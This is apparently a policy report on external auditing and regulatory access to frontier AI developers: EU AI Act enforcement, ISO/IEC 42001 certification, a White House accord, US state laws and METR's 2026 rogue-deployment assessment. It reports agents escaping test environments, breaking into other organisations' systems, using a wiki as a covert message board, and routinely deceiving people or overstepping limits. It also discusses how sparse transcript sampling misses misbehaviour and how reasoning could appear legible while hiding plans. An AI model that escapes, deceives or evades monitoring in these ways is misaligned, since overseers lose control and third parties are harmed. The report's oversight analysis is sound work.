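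In October the AI Office wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic about the break-ins by Claude models during tests. Euronews reported that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, monitoring of how models are used, and external evaluation. The office may therefore learn how much access these companies' outside evaluators had.

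On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies, and a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. So the Commission has used Article 91 but has announced no compulsory evaluation of either company's models under Article 92. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is separate from the AI Office, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and began testing both.

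The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the Act applies, because the Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during testing. Stanciuc reports that legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, while people familiar with the case think they could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act is interpreted as not covering them, the Commission's powers will be weakest over unreleased models, which outsiders also know least about.

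Staffing is another limit. The Code's lead drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In July 2026 its evaluation unit had 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size will probably have to choose its cases carefully or rely heavily on outside experts.

### Information that passes between companies

Article 53 of the Act requires a model's developer to give downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, documentation of its capabilities and limits. These companies get less than the AI Office, which can also ask for the technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model.

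Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems. If a firm builds a hiring tool with a component bought from a supplier, for example, the two must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. If another company later turns the tool into a substantially different high-risk product, that company takes over the legal responsibilities and the original firm must cooperate with it. Both duties allow companies to protect trade secrets. No company has to follow either duty yet, because the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules that contain them.

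Outside auditors aren't party to any of these exchanges. An auditor working for the firm with the hiring tool could read what the supplier had sent if the companies' contract allowed it, but would have no right to ask the supplier for more.

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to regulators "without undue delay", and the European Commission's Code sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. The first report covers the harm, the victims and the chain of events. An analysis of the root cause can come later, and the final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

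Outsiders can't easily check whether a company met its deadline. On September 5, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

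| Information | Who receives it | Does an outside evaluator or auditor see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model access and test information under the Code | The evaluator the company has chosen | Yes, as far as it is "adequate" |
| Full Model Report | AI Office | Not by right; the public may get a summary |
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Not by right |
| Documentation for downstream providers | Companies building on the model | Only if one of them shares it |
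| Agreements and information under Article 25 (not yet in force) | The companies in the supply chain | Only if they share it |
| Serious-incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Not by right |
| Answers to Article 91 requests | Commission | Not by right |
| Access to a model under Article 92 | Commission and any experts it appoints | Yes, if the Commission appoints them |

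The Code states that evidence about an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices the incident. It therefore requires the developer to keep track of relevant information in advance and store its incident records for at least five years. The developer must also tell downstream companies, users and others how to report incidents to it or to the authorities. But the Code doesn't require a victim to preserve its server logs or hand them over, and Article 91 requests go only to the developer of the model. These limits are a serious problem when several organisations hold the evidence.

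The AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for downstream providers who think a model's developer has broken the rules. The European Commission promises to keep these reports confidential, which should encourage people to submit them but also prevents outside auditors from seeing them.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives auditors a legal right of access. It applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditor "access to all relevant data and premises", and answer the auditor's questions orally or in writing. It must not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

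The platform still chooses its auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the law bans fees that depend on the result and bars an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it.

An auditor who can't examine something has to explain why in the report, much as a financial auditor must disclose limits on the scope of an audit. The platform publishes the report and may remove confidential information, but regulators get the full version and the reasons for the removals. A frontier AI company that signs the Code doesn't have to commission a comparable audit of its whole operation.

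In the first reports, published in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about some of the most disputed questions. These auditors held back because the cases were still open, and a stronger right to see data wouldn't have changed that.

The Digital Services Act can apply to AI tools that are part of a large platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X under that law in January 2026 over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. However, the right of access in Article 37 comes from the platform's legal status, so it doesn't let an auditor examine an unreleased model at a separate AI company.

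## Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

Several frontier AI companies voluntarily pay outside auditors to check them every year against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. A company that passes gets a certificate to show its customers.

The certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and records a company uses to run its AI work. It doesn't certify that any particular model is safe, and it must include a statement that the company can't use it to label products.

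### What the standard asks for

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces the full text of the international standard unchanged. It requires a company to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks to itself, to individuals and to society, choose measures against those risks, and keep records. The company must also audit itself at planned intervals and have top managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and giving outsiders a way to report harm. The company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability.

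The company makes most of the important choices itself, including which parts of the business the management system covers, which risks are acceptable, and how to test its models. The standard sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. If a company found that a new model helps beginners write malware, it could record the risk, have the designated manager accept it, release the model and still conform to the standard, though an auditor could object if the risk assessment was clearly inadequate.

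The control on event logs is similarly loose. It calls for logs at least while an AI system is in use and lets the company decide whether to keep them in earlier phases. Those phases matter a lot for frontier developers, as the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing showed.

### How a certification audit works

Private certification firms, not ISO, do the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the firms. An older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the general rules for certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces the wording of both. The certification firm LRQA describes its procedure in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*.

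Before the audit, the certifier discusses the scope and agrees on the dates with the company. The company learns who the auditors are early enough to object to any of them.

Stage 1 is mainly a document review, which usually takes LRQA two days. The auditors read the AI policy, risk assessments, statement of applicability and internal audit records, and talk to top managers. They then plan stage 2, which LRQA confirms only after an independent review of the stage 1 results.

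In stage 2 the auditors check whether the company follows its own rules. They interview staff, watch people work and read records. A guide, often an employee, accompanies each auditor unless both sides agree otherwise, and may arrange the interviews. The audit rules forbid guides from influencing the audit, but staff may still speak less freely in front of a colleague. The audit rules allow other methods, but don't require anyone to test a model. LRQA mentions "functional testing", but mostly of things like committees, risk assessment processes and complaint handling.

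Auditors see only a sample of the records. The rules call for "appropriate sampling" but do not require it to be random. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the company that sampling leaves some uncertainty. LRQA warns its clients that an area without findings may still have problems.

Findings are either major or minor. LRQA counts a finding as major if part of the system is missing or has failed, or if the evidence raises significant doubt that the company can meet its own policy or the law. A minor finding is a weakness that hasn't yet had a significant effect. The certifier must verify the fix for a major finding before it issues a certificate, and if it can't do so within six months, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor finding, an acceptable plan to fix it is enough. The people who decide on the certificate can't be the ones who did the audit.

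Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year, and LRQA normally visits every six months. The auditors look at internal audits, complaints, changes to the system and whether the company has fixed earlier problems. After three years the company needs a full renewal audit. If it refuses these audits, the certifier must suspend the certificate. The certifier can also visit unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint, if it has told clients the conditions under which it might do so.

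### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) states that it sets specific competence criteria because certifying AI management is new. According to NABCB, each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. Until as late as 2027, a team leader can count three information-security audits in place of three AI audits.

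An auditor with a year of AI-related work can probably judge whether a company keeps its risk records properly, but probably not whether its test for deceptive behaviour works. The audit team can bring in technical experts, but they only advise the auditors.

An annex to the standard governs how much time an audit takes. The certifier can divide the calculated time among its auditors but can't reduce the total, and it must add time if it needs to evaluate the company's fixes.

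To stay independent, the certifier can't sell its clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also can't do their internal audits, even under another name. It can't outsource the certification audit. People who have consulted for a client normally can't take part in its audits for two years. This two-year rule is stricter than AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman criticised for not covering past consulting.

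ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the company will withhold any relevant information as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, it must tell the company that the audit "cannot take place until appropriate access arrangements are granted". The two sides must also agree on safeguards for trade secrets.

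This is a good rule because a company that withholds essential records gets no certificate. But if the certifier decides it can do the audit without the withheld records, it doesn't have to note their absence on the certificate. The rule also depends on the company being honest about what it is withholding.

### Suppliers and outsourced work

AI companies rent computing power, buy data and build on each other's models. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to control any outside services that matter to its AI management system. Its guidance is that companies should decide how closely to monitor each supplier, obtain adequate documentation, and demand corrective action if a supplied model doesn't perform as intended.

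The certifier checks that the company does this. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also make sure the company's risk assessment covers connections to services outside the certified scope, such as shared databases or an outsourced business function. But the rules in NABCB's checklist don't give the certifier a right to inspect the supplier's records. The company has to provide access to its own processes, records and staff, but its agreement with the certifier doesn't bind the supplier.

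Microsoft's certificate, for example, covers a service that offers OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Auditors can ask Microsoft what documentation it received about those models and what it does when one goes wrong, but the certificate gives them no right to see OpenAI's training logs.

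Auditors can still see some supplier evidence:

- They can read whatever the supplier has already given the company, including technical documentation and correspondence about faults.
- The company's contract with the supplier may include a right of inspection that extends to its auditors.
- The supplier may have its own certificate, or an independent auditor's report on its controls. In that case another auditor has seen at least some of its records, but the company learns only what the supplier passes on.

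Outsiders can also send evidence to a certifier by making a complaint. If Hugging Face complained to OpenAI's certifier about the attack, the certifier would have to consider whether OpenAI's management system was working, and could follow up with a short-notice audit. This is one of the few ways a victim's evidence could reach a developer's auditor. However, Hugging Face would have no duty to hand over its server logs, and OpenAI would have a say in whether the outcome became public.

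### Which developers have certificates

Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. Their public descriptions of what the certificates cover are short:

- OpenAI has the broadest. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a system "covering OpenAI’s consumer and business AI products and models", in its role as a producer and provider of AI.
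- Anthropic lists the standard among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API.
- Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* names Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- Microsoft's certificate covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
- IBM has certification for its Granite family of open models.

None of these descriptions mentions unreleased models or internal deployment. OpenAI's "products and models" might include some, but a customer can't tell. Brundage and colleagues warn about this portfolio blindness.

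Other public records add little. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of its business services are covered by three other audit programmes, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard without giving the certificate's scope or any findings. The certifier must disclose a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks, although clients can request exceptions, for example for security reasons.

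The earliest certificates also predate ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers, which came out in July 2025. Google Cloud announced its first certificate in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*), and Anthropic (2025) followed in January. Their auditors therefore didn't yet have to meet the standard's requirements on competence and audit time.

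### Is a certificate worth having?

Bologa argues that certificates give "nervous corporate customers" evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI. She calls ISO/IEC 42001 the first global trust mark for AI. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told her that it is hard for rigid laws to keep up with the technology, while standards gave his company a structure for managing risk.

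Certification has some advantages over the one-off assessments that frontier developers usually arrange. Every company faces the same basic requirements. Auditors who return each year can see whether the company kept last year's promises, which a three-week test before a release can't show. Accreditation bodies also assess the certifiers and can observe their audits. Anthropic's certifier, Schellman, is accredited by the American body ANAB. Britain's national accreditation service approved BSI in January 2026, making it the first certifier under the service's scheme for this standard.

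The main objection to certification is that the audit examines the process and not the result. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* presents the standard as a way to govern an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". EY CertifyPoint (2026) states a similar limit on a certificate under ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management: it offers no assurance about how well the certified organisation performs. An AI certificate does not show a buyer that a chatbot is safe.

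The company also chooses its certifier and pays the fees. The rules forbid the certifier from letting commercial pressure compromise its impartiality and require it to review its sources of income, but they don't limit how much of that income can come from one client. The environmental-audit trial that Raji and colleagues cite suggests that a ban on consulting doesn't solve this problem.

Secrecy is at least as serious a problem, because the certifier must treat almost everything it learns as confidential. LRQA won't release a report without the client's permission unless the accreditation body requires it. Anthropic described its certificate as "independent validation" of a framework that includes rigorous testing, but readers can't see which tests the auditors looked at, what they found wrong, or how much Anthropic withheld.

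Bologa argues for certificates based on their value to buyers, not on any measured drop in accidents or misuse. A lower accident rate among certified companies wouldn't prove that the audits helped, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. To determine whether the audits helped, researchers would need to know what the auditors found and what the companies then changed, but the confidentiality rules keep that information from them.

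## The White House accord and US state laws on outside auditors

No US federal law requires frontier AI companies to hire outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised to do so.

The accord is voluntary and lets companies decide almost everything about the audit. State laws are binding, but those in California and New York mainly require companies to publish information about their safety work. Illinois goes further and will require outside audits starting in 2028.

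### What the companies signed

The document is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

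1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also make sure its models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
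3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The outsider independently assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the people running the controls and both sets of auditors, receives their reports, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The wording on hacking follows incidents at three of the signatories. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

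The first layer covers training, so an auditor who checks those controls should be looking at unreleased models as well as products. The public descriptions of developers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates don't mention unreleased models.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody has yet announced a way to enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it might act against a company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one, but probably not against a company that commissioned a poor audit.

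### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no dates. On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House published deadlines that evening. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
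| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the first report in 2028, and still have met every deadline.

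Under these deadlines, the auditor also arrives up to a month before the company must have minimum standards for its controls, and so may have little to audit against at first. The board committee is supposed to meet by the end of January, but even an AAL-1 audit, the lightest kind, takes a few weeks, so the committee's first review will probably rely on the company's own account of its compliance.

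*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post's report of the meeting, names no auditor for any of the six companies. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, so it is an obvious candidate for those four. Nvidia and SpaceX were not part of that assessment and may have no earlier work to build on.

### What the accord leaves to the companies

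The third layer is a single sentence. It commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the wording quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Most of what determines the value of an audit is missing:

| | What the accord contains | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | A subject for the audit: controls, monitoring and detection | Any right to query models, read logs or transcripts, or interview staff, and any minimum time |
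| Independence | The word "independent" | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and any rule on conflicts of interest |
| Standard of work | A test: whether the controls operate "as intended" | Qualifications, methods, and how to check that records are genuine and complete |
| Reporting line | Reports go to the board committee | Any report to the government, and who can dismiss the auditor |
| Publication | A hope that the layers will give the public confidence | Any duty to publish findings, and any limit on redaction |
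| Evidence held by others | Nothing | Any duty on suppliers, customers or victims to cooperate |

The phrase "as intended" matters because the company decides what each control is intended to do. If a company plans to monitor its AI agents by reading one transcript in a hundred, and staff do so, the control operates as intended, even though it will miss most agents that misbehave only once. Auditors who examine the financial controls of large US listed companies have to check whether a control is well designed as well as whether it works. The accord requires auditors to check only whether it works as intended, although a good auditor would check both.

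"Auditor or evaluator" is also loose, because an evaluator may do no more than test models. The White House's December statement mentions only an auditor, to be hired "to monitor model safety". That sounds like a continuing job rather than a one-time check, but one phrase in a short statement is weak evidence.

The reporting line is the best part of the accord, because an auditor who reports to independent directors can raise findings that managers dislike. In US listed companies, the directors on the audit committee also appoint the financial auditor and set the fee. The accord gives its committee oversight of the auditor but doesn't mention appointment or fees, so managers could still choose someone lenient. The committee's independence will also vary between companies. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

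An auditor without a right of access may also see the official controls but miss how people use them. On the day of the signing, according to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails. An auditor under the accord might never see such emails, because the company can decide that documents describing its controls are enough.

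Very different audits would therefore satisfy the accord. One company could give an auditor a year of access to every model, while another could pay for a week of document review. The accord could have narrowed this range by requiring a published minimum, such as AEF-1 or the AAL-1 baseline that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

### What auditors and critics think

Some of the clearest criticism of the accord comes from Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, an assessment firm that certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001. In a Fortune opinion piece, *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. In one of her examples, a firm helps a developer design its controls and then reviews them favourably. In another, major risks fall outside the agreed scope, and customers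 mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business relationships before the work begins, and an independent check on the quality of each assessment. She also wants reports to state what the assessor left out, and thinks assessors need enough evidence and the freedom to report bad news.

These demands are sensible, and they would also bring business to accredited firms like Desai's. Accreditation would do little to improve access, since an accredited auditor still depends on what the company hands over. Desai concedes that experience in assurance doesn't qualify anyone to assess every aspect of an AI system, and that technical evaluators have skills her profession lacks. She praises a new joint service from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines an established security examination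 with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that sells compliance audits, is open about his interest. According to the summary of his article, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a credible market protects the public and also protects auditors who work carefully "from being undercut by those who don't." Undercutting is a real danger here because a company that just needs an auditor by December 31 has little reason to pay more for a strict one.

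The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, likes the voluntary approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, who used to chair the Federal Communications Commission and has long favoured a new federal agency for digital companies, objects to the self-regulation itself. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's text on the auditor supports him. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told NPR that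 only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Neither man sells audits, but both want the government to do more.

Trump doesn't seem to expect much from outside inspection. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters after the meeting. Zuckerberg was more hopeful and called the accord "a start".

### California and New York: disclosure without audits

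In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have had the right to see unredacted material as needed for the audit, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing among other things that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

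SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect in January 2026. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The developer can comply by stating that none were involved. SB 53 doesn't require an audit or give outside evaluators a right to any evidence.

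The law could still help auditors. The published framework gives them specific promises to check. The company may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if someone later gains the right to see it. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk can lead to fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

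SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries aren't public, and an auditor sees them only if the company shares them.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving the developer to get around its controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, even if the records would be useful to an investigator.

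Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The act doesn't require an outside audit or give auditors a right to evidence.

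### Illinois and the pressure for stricter laws

The Illinois requirement is the most significant state law for auditors because a frontier developer will no longer be able to comply just by disclosing that it had no audit. The audits will reveal little, however, if the developer can comply by showing the auditor only a few policies, which is why the clause on unredacted material in SB 1047 was so important.

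The incidents of 2026 have given supporters of such laws a new argument. The lead sponsors of three state laws called reports of agents hacking companies and cheating on tests "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. Congress has tried to override state AI laws, but states have so far kept passing more. Companies that operate nationally may have to meet several sets of definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation.

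Lawsuits are another way to get evidence. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a California class action over the Hugging Face attack accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's computer crime law. If the case goes ahead, they can demand relevant documents from OpenAI before trial and ask the court to compel other organisations to produce theirs. The accord, SB 53 and the RAISE Act give auditors no comparable powers. But a lawsuit is slow, and the parties may settle before the public learns anything.

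### Independent verification organisations

Some reformers want the government to license private auditors instead of doing the audits itself. Under this approach, a state sets the safety goals and approves independent verification organisations (IVOs) that meet its conditions. A developer chooses an IVO, which examines the developer's models and decides whether they meet the goals. In many versions, joining is voluntary, and a developer that passes gets some protection in court.

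California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was an early state bill on outside auditing. In its original form, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year.

Licensing would fill several of the gaps in the accord. The state could refuse a licence to an auditor with conflicts of interest, and could make access to logs and staff a condition of certification. It could also withdraw the licence of an auditor who missed obvious problems. But developers would still choose among competing verifiers, and would have a reason to pick the most lenient. Legal protection for certified developers would make this worse, because a lenient certificate could prevent a victim from winning damages.

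*Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes a stricter version. It would require either an IVO or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to vet models before release, and would ban the release of any model that fails. Developers currently submit models to CAISI voluntarily. Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, it would pay for 25 to 50 AAL-1 audits if CAISI did nothing else. If an AAL-3 audit cost $3 million a year, auditing five companies would use up the whole budget.

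The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. The proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The proposal also relies on private assessors, most of whom don't exist yet. The institute counts about five frontier developers and suggests that, with so few to check, government assessors could be faster and more independent.

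That is a strong argument for starting with government assessors, at least for the largest developers. IVOs make more sense if the number of companies grows or if the government can't hire enough experts. Either way, the law would have to specify what the assessor can see. A licence from one state would not by itself give the assessor access to the records of a cloud provider or a victim elsewhere.

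## METR's assessments of AI companies in 2026

METR's work in 2026 is the best evidence of how much AI companies will show an outside assessor when no law requires it. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Much of its earlier work tested one model at a time, often before release. In 2026 it also assessed four companies at once and reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR published the main terms of this work, so outsiders can compare what it saw with what it was allowed to publish.

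### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in their own work. It wanted to know whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR had announced in late 2025 that it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry.

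The exercise had six steps:

1. **Agreements.** METR made pilot agreements with the companies. A company could leave at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left.
2. **Evidence.** The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
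3. **Testing.** METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones.
4. **Private reports.** METR wrote a separate report for each company.
5. **Approval of evidence.** Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could ask METR to remove the rest or make it anonymous.
6. **Publication.** METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned date. This was a notice and not a request for approval, though METR made minor corrections and added some information in response.

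The companies therefore controlled the evidence but not METR's conclusions. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

METR's public report states that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the companies was "important to our conclusions". METR acknowledges that this judgement of importance was subjective. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR didn't flag those removals individually. That is tolerable for a reader who only wants METR's opinion, but a researcher who wants to check the reasoning has less evidence to work with and can't tell how much was removed.

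A bigger weakness is that a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without the public ever learning that it took part. METR lists Amazon as a past partner in pilot risk assessments, although Amazon isn't in the Frontier Risk Report. Amazon may simply have joined a different pilot, but outsiders can't tell because companies could withdraw silently. METR offered this option to encourage companies to join an unprecedented process, and acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

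### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organised the evidence by asking whether the agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed.

To assess whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a rogue deployment would require if people were looking for it.

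To assess motive, METR compiled a catalogue of incidents in which agents had misbehaved, drawn from public documents, private reports by the companies, and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident on two scales. Overreach was how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of its test environment. Deceptiveness was what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying or erasing evidence.

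METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This is only partly reassuring, because METR's catalogue would not include an attempt that an agent had successfully hidden.

Opportunity depends on the company's safeguards, especially on whether monitors can read an agent's reasoning. METR used non-public information about the models' architecture to establish that none of the four companies' best models could reason through long chains of steps without writing them down. It also looked at models' performance on four benchmarks when they couldn't reason in writing, and at experiments on how misleading written reasoning can be.

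METR had to rely on the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training could produce reasoning that reads well but hides the model's real plan. An outsider with access to the finished model can look for signs of this but can't easily confirm what happened in training.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

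### What four companies' evidence could and couldn't show

Having evidence from four companies let METR describe a pattern of agent misbehaviour across the industry, rather than what might have been a quirk of one company's training. It also let METR include incidents that the companies had reported only in private. METR says the project's breadth also let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that its earlier work had needed.

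Because the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, it does not show how common misbehaviour is or which company has the worst agents. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a count by company would make the more careful company look worse.

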